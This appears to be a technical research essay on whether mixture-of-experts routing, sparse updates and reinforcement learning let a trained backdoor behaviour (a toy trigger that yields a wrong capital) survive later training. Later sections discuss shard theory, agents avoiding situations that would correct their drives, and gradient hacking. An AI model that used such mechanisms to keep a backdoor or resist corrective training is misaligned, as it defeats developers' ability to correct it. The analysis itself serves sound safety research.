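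A behavior can be protected without complete separation. On average, two tokens share about 7 of the 72 experts each uses, and a behavior may depend on only a few of those. If it depends on five experts in five different layers, a random token has a 60% chance of using none of them. But even a small dataset has many tokens, and 100 random ones would probably use all 744 of this model's routed experts.

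Splitting experts into smaller ones does not reduce the average overlap between tokens under random routing. If each token uses 3 of 31 experts in a layer, a second token uses on average about 9.7% of the first token's experts. If a developer splits every expert in two and activates 6 of 62, that share is still 9.7%, but the chance that the two tokens share no experts in the layer falls from 0.73 to 0.53. The average overlap falls only if each token uses a smaller share of the experts.

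Learned routing can produce more or less overlap than random routing. Similar tokens tend to go to the same experts, while dissimilar tokens may overlap less than chance. A pair that the router separates in one layer is also more likely to be separated in the next, so multiplying the per-layer probabilities is misleading. Suppose half of all pairs are dissimilar and share no expert with probability 0.95 per layer, while the other half do so with probability 0.51. The average is still 0.73, but almost 15% of pairs share no expert in any layer, nearly 300 times as many as if every pair had probability 0.73.

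Routers also use experts unevenly. In the final layers of both base models that Bar Joseph and colleagues examined, Hebrew tokens went to a narrow subset of experts, while English tokens were spread more widely. Uneven use makes two tokens more likely to share an expert. If a router sends each token to one of 31 experts, two random tokens share an expert 3.2% of the time when all experts are used equally, and 6% of the time when five experts receive half the tokens.

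### Domains do not follow expert boundaries

If experts specialized neatly by subject, the random calculation would greatly underestimate how separate recipes and trivia are. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested for this specialization in six MoE models by examining the individual neurons inside each expert. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the layer's output, which depends on its activation, the size of its outgoing weights and its expert's gate weight. For each of nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they then listed the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

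Lists of important neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% when they came from two samples of the same domain, and by 15% to 24% when they came from different domains. The overlap between different domains is still two to four times the about 6% expected from random lists.

The experts were partly specialized by domain. Of the neurons that Zhou and colleagues found on only one group's list, 66% to 83% were in the 13% to 23% of experts where that group was overrepresented. The routers also sent more of a group's own text to these experts, by 4 to 26 percentage points. However, on average only 28% to 40% of the neurons on a group's list were exclusive to it. The same expert usually held important neurons for several domains, so developers had no clear boundary for separating one domain's weights from another's.

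Two domains that share an expert may still rely on partly different neurons within it. Two lists of neurons from the same domain overlapped by 22 to 40 percentage points more than they would have if each expert had contributed the same number of neurons at random, so a domain relies on particular neurons within an expert. But the router does not keep these neurons separate. Once an expert is active, any of its neurons can receive a gradient, including those that contribute little. The protection inside an expert is therefore of the same kind as in a dense model.

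These domains are also much broader than a trigger. "What is the capital of Peru?" belongs to the same domain with or without "Quartz ledger:" in front of it, so the two prompts probably share most of their important neurons. Format makes some difference, since multiple-choice and open-ended versions of similar material shared 35% of their listed neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A behavior triggered by a format may therefore be somewhat more separate than one triggered by a phrase in an otherwise ordinary question.

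### Attention and collisions on a route

The router can separate two inputs only if it can tell them apart from the list of numbers it reads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, argue that attention makes this difficult. Each attention head extracts different information, such as the subject of a text or the position of a token. The model combines the heads' outputs into one list before the router chooses an expert, so the router must base a single choice on all of this information, and tokens with quite different features end up with the same expert.

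Chen and colleagues measured these collisions by labeling each token with a combination of four features: which of two datasets it came from, the stance the text expressed, how common the token was and where it appeared. For each route, meaning the expert a token goes to in a given layer, they calculated an effective number of combinations:

N_eff = 1 / Σ p(c)², summed over the combinations c

Here p(c) is the share of the route's old-task tokens that have combination c. If four combinations each account for a quarter of the tokens, N_eff is 4. If one accounts for 70% and three others for 10% each, N_eff is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. A route with only one combination has an N_eff of 1, and the averages were substantially above 1 throughout the model.

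Training on new tasks raised the loss on old tasks more on routes with a higher N_eff. Chen and colleagues grouped the routes so that each group handled about the same number of old-task tokens, so a few rarely used routes probably did not produce the pattern. It is still a correlation, and their explanation for it is less secure. They found that gradients from different combinations pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and they infer that the combinations interfere when they share weights. But by the interference formula, nearly orthogonal gradients interfere very little, and only opposing gradients cause harm. Their theorem does not settle this, because it assumes that an update has some minimum chance of damaging every combination outside a small protected group. Averages over many tokens can also hide conflicts between individual tokens.

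To reduce collisions, Chen and colleagues split the router's input into slices that match the attention heads and gave each slice its own router and experts. They tested this head-wise routing on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks including classifying Chinese posts by stance, completing Python code and simplifying German news. They measured backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after training on later ones. Values closer to zero mean less forgetting.

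| What they trained | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | −19.0% | −7.3% |
| LoRA with a constraint that keeps updates for different tasks orthogonal | −8.1% | −5.4% |
| Four experts per layer, one active | −11.2% | −5.5% |
| Head-wise routing | −4.5% | −5.1% |

Head-wise routing cut forgetting by more than half compared with ordinary experts in the small model, but barely reduced it in the large one. Chen and colleagues report no variation between runs for these figures, so the 0.4-point difference in the large model may be noise. The large model forgot much less than the small one under every method except head-wise routing, so better separation had less forgetting to prevent. At both sizes, ordinary experts also led to slightly more forgetting than the method with orthogonal updates, which uses no router.

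The number of possible routes explains only a small part of head-wise routing's advantage. Eight heads with a choice of four experts each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations of experts, while a single router with four experts gives only four. To test whether this difference mattered, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 26 experts, 5 of them active, which has 65,780 possible sets and a similar number of parameters. Its backward transfer was −9.3%, only a little better than that of the single router with four experts.

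The number of shared experts alone also can't explain the difference in forgetting. If routing were random, two tokens would share 25% of their active experts under head-wise routing and 19% when 5 of 26 experts are active, yet head-wise routing led to less forgetting. If separation is responsible, the effect depends on which inputs share an expert. The lower N_eff under head-wise routing is consistent with this.

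In all these experiments, Chen and colleagues froze the original model, including its attention weights, and trained only the added experts and the routers. Their results therefore concern what attention feeds into the router. They don't measure the damage from updates to attention itself, which full fine-tuning would add to the collisions.

### Drift in the router and in the experts

A behavior can disappear because its expert has changed or because the router no longer sends the trigger to that expert. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes, which they call expert drift and router drift. They added small trainable experts to the feed-forward layers of a model that answers questions about images and trained it on eight tasks in sequence.

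Router drift was measured by running the first task's test questions through the router after each later task. The router's choices moved steadily away from the original ones. This drift could hide a behavior without erasing it, because an intact expert is of little use if its inputs go to other experts.

To detect expert drift, Xie and colleagues saved the experts after each task, froze them and retrained only the router on data from the first task. The retrained router did not restore the original accuracy, as it should have if misrouting had been the only problem, and the accuracy it could recover fell as training on other tasks continued. The experts themselves had therefore lost part of what they needed to perform the first task.

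One of the lost behaviors was capitalizing answers. The first task, ScienceQA, has multiple-choice science questions with answers such as "A", while the answers in the second, TextVQA, are mostly lowercase. After training on TextVQA, the model answered many science questions correctly but wrote "a" instead of "A", so the automatic scoring marked 70.6% of its otherwise correct answers as wrong. ScienceQA scores recovered after the third task, whose labels often begin with a capital letter, and fell sharply again after the fifth, whose answers are mostly lowercase.

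The later tasks covered the choice between capitals and lowercase, which the model made with weights that all the tasks shared. A simple check would have found no coverage of the uppercase habit, because none of the later tasks contained the science questions. The experts did not separate a ScienceQA habit from a TextVQA habit, even though the two tasks came at different times and had different kinds of questions.

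This experiment may overstate how much experts drift in models that leave most of them idle. In Xie and colleagues' formula for their baseline, every expert contributes in proportion to its gate weight, so none is idle.

SAME, the method Xie and colleagues propose, keeps a running summary of the inputs that each layer received during earlier tasks. It uses this summary to limit router updates that would reroute old inputs, and to shrink expert updates in directions that old inputs use heavily. It also temporarily freezes experts that mattered for earlier tasks but are of little use for the current one. The average final accuracy over the eight tasks rose from 50.6% to 61.3% with the router rule alone, to 65.9% with the expert rule added, and to 66.8% with freezing added. Router drift thus seems to have caused much of the loss. But they added the components in a fixed order, so the gains do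 not measure how much each would achieve alone.

Pretraining provides further evidence that experts can change while the routing stays nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of two open MoE models, OLMoE and OpenMoE, and looked for steps in which no more than 5% of the routing load moved but the ranking of neurons changed noticeably. They found 240 such cases in OLMoE, and 209 of them met the same criteria on a second set of text.

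Post-training changed the neurons much less than pretraining did. In the two model families that Zhou and colleagues tracked through post-training, the median correlation between successive neuron rankings was above 0.99. The rankings changed more in the first step, from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, where the correlations were 0.97 and 0.85. These measurements use ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about a rare trigger, but they suggest that experts in a released model drift less during further tuning than they did in pretraining.

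### Load balancing sends tokens to idle experts

The load-balancing penalty discourages idle experts. A common form multiplies the share of tokens each expert receives by the average probability the router gives that expert, then adds up the products. Suppose four experts receive 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% of the tokens. Raising the busiest expert's average probability by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the sum, while raising the idle expert's adds nothing. Training therefore shifts probability towards the idle expert until it starts receiving tokens.

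The penalty depends only on the current training data. An expert that handles "Quartz ledger:" and other old material counts as idle when the new data are all recipes, even if it was busy in earlier training. The penalty then pushes the router to send recipes to that expert, and the gradients from those recipes change its weights. This pressure continues even when the model already predicts the recipes well, because the penalty is separate from the prediction loss.

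The strength of this effect depends on a coefficient that the developer sets. Bar Joseph and colleagues compared three values while continuing to pretrain their models on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. At the commonly used value of 0.02, the loss rose sharply early in training and recovered slowly. At 0.002 it fell smoothly, so they chose that value. With the penalty switched off, the experts' assignments stayed closer to those of the original model, but the routing adapted less to the new data.

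A developer who wants to preserve old behaviors could therefore switch off the penalty and accept weaker adaptation. That would remove the deliberate pressure on idle experts, but the prediction loss would still update the router. The comparison measured only adaptation to Hebrew, so it does not show how much this change would protect old behaviors.

### Weight decay without a gradient

Weight decay can weaken an expert that receives no tokens. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. After n steps without a gradient, a weight has shrunk to about e^(−ηλn) of its original size.

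Weight decay shrinks an idle expert's weights by only about 0.1% during a short round of fine-tuning, but long continued pretraining can shrink them drastically. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, typical of pretraining, 100,000 steps leave only about 5% of their original size. Learning rates usually fall during training, which slows the shrinkage. If the rate fell linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero over the 100,000 steps, about 22% would remain.

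An inactive expert's output shrinks faster than its weights. In many current models, an expert multiplies the results of two weight matrices and passes the product through a third. After 20,000 steps at the pretraining settings, each weight retains 55% of its size, but a neuron with a positive gating input contributes at most about 17% (0.55³) of what it did before. Active experts undergo the same decay, but gradient updates restore the weights that help them fit the data.

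Whether an idle expert's weights decay depends on how the code stores and runs the experts. In PyTorch, the optimizer skips a weight that has no recorded gradient but applies weight decay to one whose recorded gradient is zero. If the code stores each expert separately and never runs an idle one, the idle expert has no gradient and stays unchanged. If the code stores all of a layer's experts in one block, the idle expert's part of the gradient is filled with zeros and its weights shrink. Two implementations of the same model could therefore differ in how well they preserve an unused behavior.

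Weight decay cannot explain the forgetting that Chen and colleagues measured. At their learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and decay of 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient would still have 99% of its value after 10,000 steps.

### How much sparsity gradient descent needs

An experiment on a much simpler model suggests how small the active share may have to be before gradient descent stops interfering with old knowledge. In a 2024 study of learning from changing data streams, Liu and colleagues trained a linear model to predict a wavy function of a single number. The number's typical value drifted during training, so the model could forget parts of the function it had not seen recently.

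A fixed rule first turned each number into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. It projected the number in random directions, placed the results on ten two-dimensional grids, and activated the four nearest points on each grid, giving every input 40 active features. Finer grids increased the total number of features, but each input still activated only 40, so it used a smaller share of the model.

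The model is linear and its features are fixed, with no attention or router that could change during training, so two inputs interfere only if they share an active feature. Even so, training with gradient descent still caused forgetting until the grids had 30 divisions on each side, or 9,000 features in total, and an input used only 0.44% of the weights.

This result is less surprising given how often two inputs would share a feature by chance. If each input's 40 features were chosen at random from 1,000, about 81% of input pairs would share at least one. With 9,000 features, about 16% would. Sharing a single feature is enough for a training step on one input to change the prediction for another, and training takes many steps.

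The MoE model with 3 of 31 active experts uses 9.7% of its expert weights for each token, 22 times the 0.44% that Liu and colleagues needed. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 6.25%, or 14 times that threshold. The comparison is rough because many neurons in an active expert may hardly respond to a given token, which would make the real overlap smaller, and because the threshold comes from one small problem and would probably differ elsewhere. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that activating a few percent of the weights will prevent interference by itself.

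### Restoring the separation, and its cost

Supporters of the architectural explanation can reply that most of these leaks come from ordinary training settings. A developer could freeze the attention layers, embeddings and router, turn off load balancing and weight decay, and make the routing more fine-grained. DES-MoE already combines several of these measures through its masks and freezing schedule, and it preserved general abilities well.

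Freezing the shared parts is not enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues kept the original model frozen, but the experts they added still lost much of what they had learned. Finer routing alone also did little in the test with 26 experts. The larger gains came from changing which inputs share an expert or from limiting the updates to experts that inputs already share. A developer therefore has to add separation to an MoE model, since a router alone does not provide it.

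Stronger separation can also make new tasks harder to learn. The clearest evidence in the SAME experiments comes from the last of the eight tasks, reading text in images, because no later task could damage it. Its accuracy was 65.8% in the unprotected baseline and 63.6% under the full method. Freezing experts had mixed effects on other tasks, raising the score on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, from 84.5% to 90.2% but lowering the score on TextVQA from 66.9% to 60.7%.

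The drawback was larger on a second benchmark of ten tasks that Xie and colleagues built. SAME raised the average from 44.5% to 46.5%, a much smaller gain than on the eight tasks. On the last two tasks listed, which involve photographs of floods and images of simple geometric objects, SAME scored 81.1% and 54.5%, while the baseline scored 90.4% and 67.0%.

Shared experts can let a model apply what it learned from one kind of data to another. When Bar Joseph and colleagues continued pretraining on Hebrew and English, the two languages came to share more experts and benchmark scores improved, although the training data could have caused both changes. Forcing the languages to stay apart might have preserved the old routing but lost some of that improvement.

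Separation does not always reduce performance, however. Head-wise routing raised the average score over all eight TRACE tasks from 37.8 to 46.7 in the small model and from 55.1 to 56.9 in the large one, and the score was highest with 16 heads, the most that Chen and colleagues tried. Their method kept dissimilar inputs apart but let inputs with a common feature share the experts for it. Whether separation hurts performance therefore depends on whether it also blocks useful sharing. In the SAME experiments, a completely isolated uppercase habit would have survived training on TextVQA's lowercase answers, but if it had already weakened, training on ImageNet's capitalized labels could not have restored it.

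## What changes under reinforcement learning

The calculations so far assume that every training example has a target. In reinforcement learning, the model (usually called the policy) instead receives rewards for outputs it produces itself. How strongly training corrects a behavior therefore depends on whether the model ever tries anything else. If the model acts in an environment, its actions also help determine which situations it is trained on.

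### Learning from sampled alternatives

Suppose the Peru model chooses between only two answers when it sees "Quartz ledger:". It answers Quito with probability p and Lima with probability 1 − p, where

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and z is the lead of Quito's score over Lima's. A slight rise in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p).

In supervised training with Lima as the target, the gradient with respect to z is p, the same error signal as for contrary coverage in the first toy example. The correction therefore grows with the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

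Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for reinforcement learning on language models, follow the slope of the expected reward instead. If Quito earns r_Q and Lima earns r_L, the expected reward is p · r_Q + (1 − p) · r_L, and its derivative with respect to z is

p(1 − p) × (r_Q − r_L)

When the behavior has probability p = 0.999, the supervised gradient is 0.999, while the policy gradient is about 0.001 times the reward difference. Reinforcement learning therefore barely changes the behavior, even though the trigger is present, the behavior occurs almost every time, and it earns less reward than the alternative.

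The gradient is so small because the model almost never answers Lima. Suppose Lima earns 1 and Quito earns 0, so the average reward is 0.001. Training weights each sampled answer by its advantage, the difference between its reward and the average. A Quito answer has an advantage of −0.001, and the slope of its log-probability is also only 0.001, so it contributes about a millionth. A Lima answer contributes about 0.998, almost as much as a supervised example, but occurs only once in 1,000 samples, so in practice the correction consists of rare, large steps.

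The table shows how long it takes to bring p down to 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.1, if each step uses the exact average gradient and the reward difference is 1.

| Starting p | Supervised gradient | Policy gradient | Supervised steps | Policy-gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 31 | 133 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 56 | 1,080 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 79 | 10,100 |

This derivation does not depend on the architecture. The self-term is as large as before and only the factor that multiplies it has shrunk, so a near-certain behavior is hard to correct in a dense layer as well as in an expert.

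Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that the expected gradient from an input vanishes as the spread of rewards across the model's possible outputs shrinks, however low the average reward is. They tested this with classifiers that had learned certain labels and were then rewarded only for a different one. Because there were few labels, they could calculate the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. Supervised training succeeded quickly, but reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, so unlucky sampling does not fully explain the problem.

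Razin and colleagues point out that language models are rarely almost certain of a whole output. But rewards can still have no spread if different outputs earn the same poor reward. A backdoor that works nearly every time may be one of the rare cases where the model is almost certain. If the backdoored output has probability 0.98 and the reward difference is 1, the policy gradient is 50 times smaller than the supervised one.

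Adam does not solve the problem when the same weights also serve other inputs, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, to which the near-certain input contributes almost nothing. If only the trigger reaches an expert, other inputs would not add larger gradients to that expert's weights, so Adam could enlarge the trigger's small gradients into nearly full-sized steps if they were steady. Separate parameters might therefore make a near-certain behavior easier to correct, though Razin and colleagues did not test this.

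With more than two possible answers, training can even increase a worse answer's lead over the best one at first. Suppose Quito has a probability of 0.998 and a reward of 0.5, Bogotá has a probability of 0.0019 and a reward of 0, and Lima has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.4991, so Quito is slightly better than average. The policy gradient is about 0.0009 for Quito's score and 0.00005 for Lima's, so Quito's lead over Lima grows. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and show that escape can take exponentially long. Their alternative rule scales each answer's contribution by both its advantage and how improbable it was, which removes the trap in the simple cases they analyze.

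### Groups in which every answer earns the same reward

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, as in Adam. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) states the consequence as a lemma, which is that the reward produces no gradient at all for that group. Only a KL penalty, if the developer uses one, can still change the weights. This penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. If the reference model also answers Quito, the penalty helps to preserve the behavior.

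At p = 0.999, all eight answers are Quito in 99.2% of groups. These groups give every weight a gradient of exactly zero, including the shared weights that MoE routing cannot protect. In the rare group with one Lima answer, dividing by the standard deviation increases that answer's advantage to about 2.6. This raises the average gradient from 0.001 to about 0.0026, still about 380 times smaller than the supervised gradient.

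Equal rewards are common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that 28% to 45% of training batches lost their signal this way when they trained models on mathematics. Rewards are equal when the answers are all wrong or all right, so equal rewards can block the gradients that would maintain a good behavior as well as those that would correct a bad one.

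Developers can change this by changing the training rule. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that resample groups whose rewards are all equal, skip prompts likely to produce such groups, or use other information to create nonzero advantages. Skipping a prompt that contains the trigger would turn contrary coverage into absent coverage. He et al. add invented reward values when calculating a group's mean and standard deviation. This cut the affected share to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes adding artificial answers with zero reward to a group in which every answer is correct. With eight correct answers and one artificial one, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.33, although larger advantages did not improve performance.

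A near-certain behavior remains hard to correct even after the advantage is restored. If all eight answers are Quito and each has an advantage of −1, the gradient's magnitude is still only 0.001, because that is the slope of Quito's log-probability. Invented rewards help more when the model's answers vary but earn the same reward.

### Sparse updates in dense models

If many gradients are close to zero, many weights should hardly change during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models, most of them dense, before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

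The weights that did change were spread across nearly all layers and matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs but updated only these weights, the models performed at least as well on the tested tasks, and their final weights were nearly identical to those from full training. Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

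Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data close to what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. A preference-training method that usually produces sparse updates left only about 7% unchanged when the data were unfamiliar to the model. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to sparsity. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) also found sparse updates in on-policy distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's predictions on the model's own outputs. Sparse updates therefore do not require a reward that scores whole answers.

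Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a mathematical explanation. They use a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information, F, which is the average squared effect of a small change in one weight on the log-probability of the model's own outputs. For each weight,

size of the expected gradient ≤ signal × √F

In reinforcement learning, the signal is the spread of rewards. In the two-answer model with a reward difference of 1 and z as the weight, the reward spread and √F both equal √(p(1 − p)), so their product is p(1 − p), which equals the policy gradient. In supervised training, the signal measures how far the targets are from the model's own outputs. At p = 0.999 with Lima as the target, √F is only 0.032, but the signal is 31.6, so the product is 0.999. Unfamiliar targets can therefore produce large gradients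 even where the model's own outputs are insensitive to a weight.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that F is often small because the likely next tokens respond similarly to a change in a weight. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that favors drinks in general may raise the scores of both "tea" and "coffee", leaving their relative probabilities almost unchanged. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 1% of weights with the highest F included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from full training.

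Learning may not require one particular set of weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes 20 training runs, each restricted to a different random 1% of the weights. Nearly all matched or exceeded full training, although the sets hardly overlapped. Zhang and colleagues found that random sets did much worse than high-F sets of the same size, so the result may depend on the model and training setup. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also compared the updates in two models trained with reinforcement learning and found their directions nearly unrelated, so two runs can change many of the same weights in different ways.

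### Changes that rounding hides

Some of the apparent sparsity comes from the way computers store numbers. Many training systems use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. Performance was identical, but the sparsity disappeared.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. This is because a weight's stored value changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.05, that is about 0.0002. At the paper's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Adam would need about 65 full-sized steps in the same direction to move the weight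 that far.

These small steps can still add up, because training systems often accumulate them in a 32-bit master copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 for each forward pass. A weight that looks unchanged may therefore be close to a visible change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms that the measured sparsity depends on the number format. It was low in 32-bit numbers, much higher in 16-bit formats and highest in 8-bit ones.

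Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also dispute the idea that unchanged weights had no gradient. When they raised the learning rate, much of the sparsity disappeared. But they argue that rounding alone cannot explain the sparsity, since the master copy accumulates small updates. In one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five runs with different data and methods changed many of the same weights. When two runs were compared, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model biases updates towards particular regions and that rounding makes this pattern more visible.

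Rounding could explain part of that overlap too. A larger weight needs a larger update before the change is visible, and all five runs started from the same weights, so rounding would tend to hide changes in the same places. Zhu and colleagues removed the overlap by rotating the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs. But the rotation also changes the size of individual weights, so this result does not fully separate their explanation from rounding.

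### Whether sparse updates protect old behaviors

These results concern sparse updates, not sparse architectures. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a dense model remains dense after a sparse update. Every input, including one with the trigger, uses the changed weights, whereas an idle expert's weights have no effect on the current output.

Updates are also sparse in MoE models. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the weights were unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an MoE model, which is well within the range they found for dense models. Zhu and colleagues found that 91.7% were unchanged in the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 36% to 80% in dense models. Idle experts could explain this difference, but it rests on one MoE model, and the runs differed in other ways. A fair test would train a dense and an MoE model on the same data at the same numerical precision.

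The number of changed weights is also a poor predictor of forgetting, because changing a few influential weights can alter an old answer and tiny changes to billions of weights can cancel out. Shenfeld and colleagues found that language models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning that performed equally well on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new and original models' outputs on the new task. In a small image experiment, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total change in the weights. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

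Further tests suggest that the data matter more than the training method. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on both correct and wrong answers from other sources gave results closer to those of supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, supervised training on the labels closest to the model's original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

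This evidence may not apply to a rare trigger. Shenfeld and colleagues measured broad abilities, and a small change in outputs on a new task does not guarantee a small change in outputs on a trigger like "Quartz ledger:". Still, gentler updates may have helped the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survive reinforcement learning, in addition to the absence of their trigger.

### Situations that the policy chooses

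In much of the reinforcement learning used for language models, the developer supplies a fixed set of prompts, so a learned behavior cannot affect whether its trigger appears in them. An agent that moves through an environment has more influence over what it encounters in training. For example, if it turns left, it may never see what happens on the right.

This influence is central to shard theory, which describes a network as a bundle of context-dependent drives. An agent's drives affect its actions, its actions affect which situations it meets, and those situations determine which drives training strengthens or weakens. A drive can therefore steer the agent away from experiences that would change that drive. For example, a person who likes quiet evenings may turn down party invitations and so never develop a taste for parties, even without planning to protect the preference.

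A simple calculation shows how ordinary training could produce this pattern. An agent enters a room with probability q. Inside, it performs an old behavior with probability p and earns nothing, or tries an alternative and earns 1. If it stays outside, it earns 0.5. The gradients, each with respect to the score behind the choice, are

gradient for the old behavior = −q · p(1 − p)

gradient for entering = q(1 − q) × ((1 − p) − 0.5)

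If p is 0.9, entering earns only 0.1 on average, so training teaches the agent to stay outside. This reduces q in the formula for the old behavior, which slows its correction. If q starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, p takes about 950 steps to fall to 0.5, compared with 133 if the agent is always in the room. If p starts at 0.99, the agent almost stops entering before the behavior has changed much. Training would then not correct the behavior in any realistic amount of time, and the agent would keep earning about 0.5 although it could have learned to earn 1.

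The example uses separate parameters for the two choices, so nothing else can disturb the old behavior. In a real network, avoiding a situation prevents direct correction of the behavior, but training on other situations can still change it through shared weights. Avoidance also removes examples that might repair the behavior, as it did for the networks trained only on the grid-crossing agent's recent experience. Avoidance would therefore protect a drive best in a model whose behaviors degrade little without continued training on them.

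Avoidance can also disappear if it reduces reward. If staying outside earned only 0.05, entering would be better even at p = 0.9, and training would gradually bring the agent back into the room. A drive can keep the agent away for long only if staying outside seems at least as good as entering, the agent rarely explores, or training has already made the avoidance nearly certain.

### What persists between episodes

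Researchers also discuss whether a model could deliberately influence its own updates, a hypothetical problem called gradient hacking. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo argues that the answer depends partly on what carries over from one episode (a complete attempt at a task) to the next. When a model first starts to resist a change, its weights are still close to their earlier values, so further training could easily push them back. If the agent's memory and surroundings reset completely after each episode, only the weights carry over, and Ngo thinks resistance would be much harder to sustain.

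If the agent's memory or its effects on the environment carry over, they can alter the conditions for later updates. Ngo notes that theories of reinforcement learning usually assume complete resets, which no agent acting in the real world has. He calls most of the argument speculative. One reader of the post compares this to a person choosing friends partly because those friends will reinforce certain habits.

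The same distinction matters for drives that don't involve anticipating training. With complete resets, the designer decides where each episode begins. Suppose 10% of the episodes in the room example begin inside the room. The agent can still avoid entering the room in the other episodes, but q never falls below 0.1, and training lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5 within about 10,800 steps. Without resets, one decision to stay outside could determine what the agent sees for a long time.

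### Why a parameter cannot resist its gradient

A model that influences its training data still has no direct control over its weights. Under plain gradient descent, a parameter stays fixed only if its partial derivative, its own entry in the gradient, is zero. If the derivative of a smooth loss is nonzero, a small change to the parameter raises the loss in one direction and lowers it in the other. For example, if the derivative is 0.3, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003.

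Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss only at the current weights. A penalty that would appear only after a larger change has no effect on the gradient, however severe it is. An update might then move the weights far enough to incur the penalty and cause a sudden failure, but the next update would be based on the slope there. Two opposing effects on the loss could also cancel, making the derivative zero for some of the weights behind a behavior. But if the behavior still lowers the reward, other weights that contribute to it can have nonzero gradients, and training can change those.

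Redundancy does not solve this problem either. Suppose a network has two identical modules, and its performance falls if their outputs differ. It might seem that neither can change without causing a mismatch. Let *a* and *b* be the two modules' parameters, and let the loss be

½ · ((a + b)/2 − 1)² + 50 · (a − b)²

The second term is the penalty for a mismatch. If both parameters are 2, they are equal, so the derivative of that term is zero for each. The first term gives both a derivative of 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, both move from 2 to 1.95 in the same step, so no mismatch occurs. Because gradient descent changes the two modules together, the penalty does not protect them as it would under random mutation, as in a genetic algorithm, which would usually change one module without the other.

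This argument holds only if both modules are active on the same input. If a router sends the input to only one of two experts, the copy in the other expert gets no gradient. But then the routing protects that copy, as it would if there were only one copy.

### What a drive can influence by its own actions

A contextual drive can influence its distributional insulation when the agent can choose its situations. It loses most of that influence when the developer supplies the prompts, uses recorded demonstrations, or starts episodes in situations the agent would otherwise avoid.

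A drive can also limit learning in situations the agent does encounter, because an agent that always acts the same way produces no other actions to compare. The designer can restore variety by first training the agent on a few supervised examples. On one question-answering task, Razin and colleagues used labeled answers for 1% of the inputs and ran 40% of the usual supervised training steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised fine-tuning.

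The designer, not the agent, sets how many experts a model has, how many are active for each token, and which weights a mask freezes. The agent can change which tokens reach an expert, and so whether that expert stays idle, but only by changing the data. If the designer starts some episodes with the trigger present, the drive fires in those episodes in both dense and MoE models. Training can correct it once the agent tries an alternative that gets more reward.

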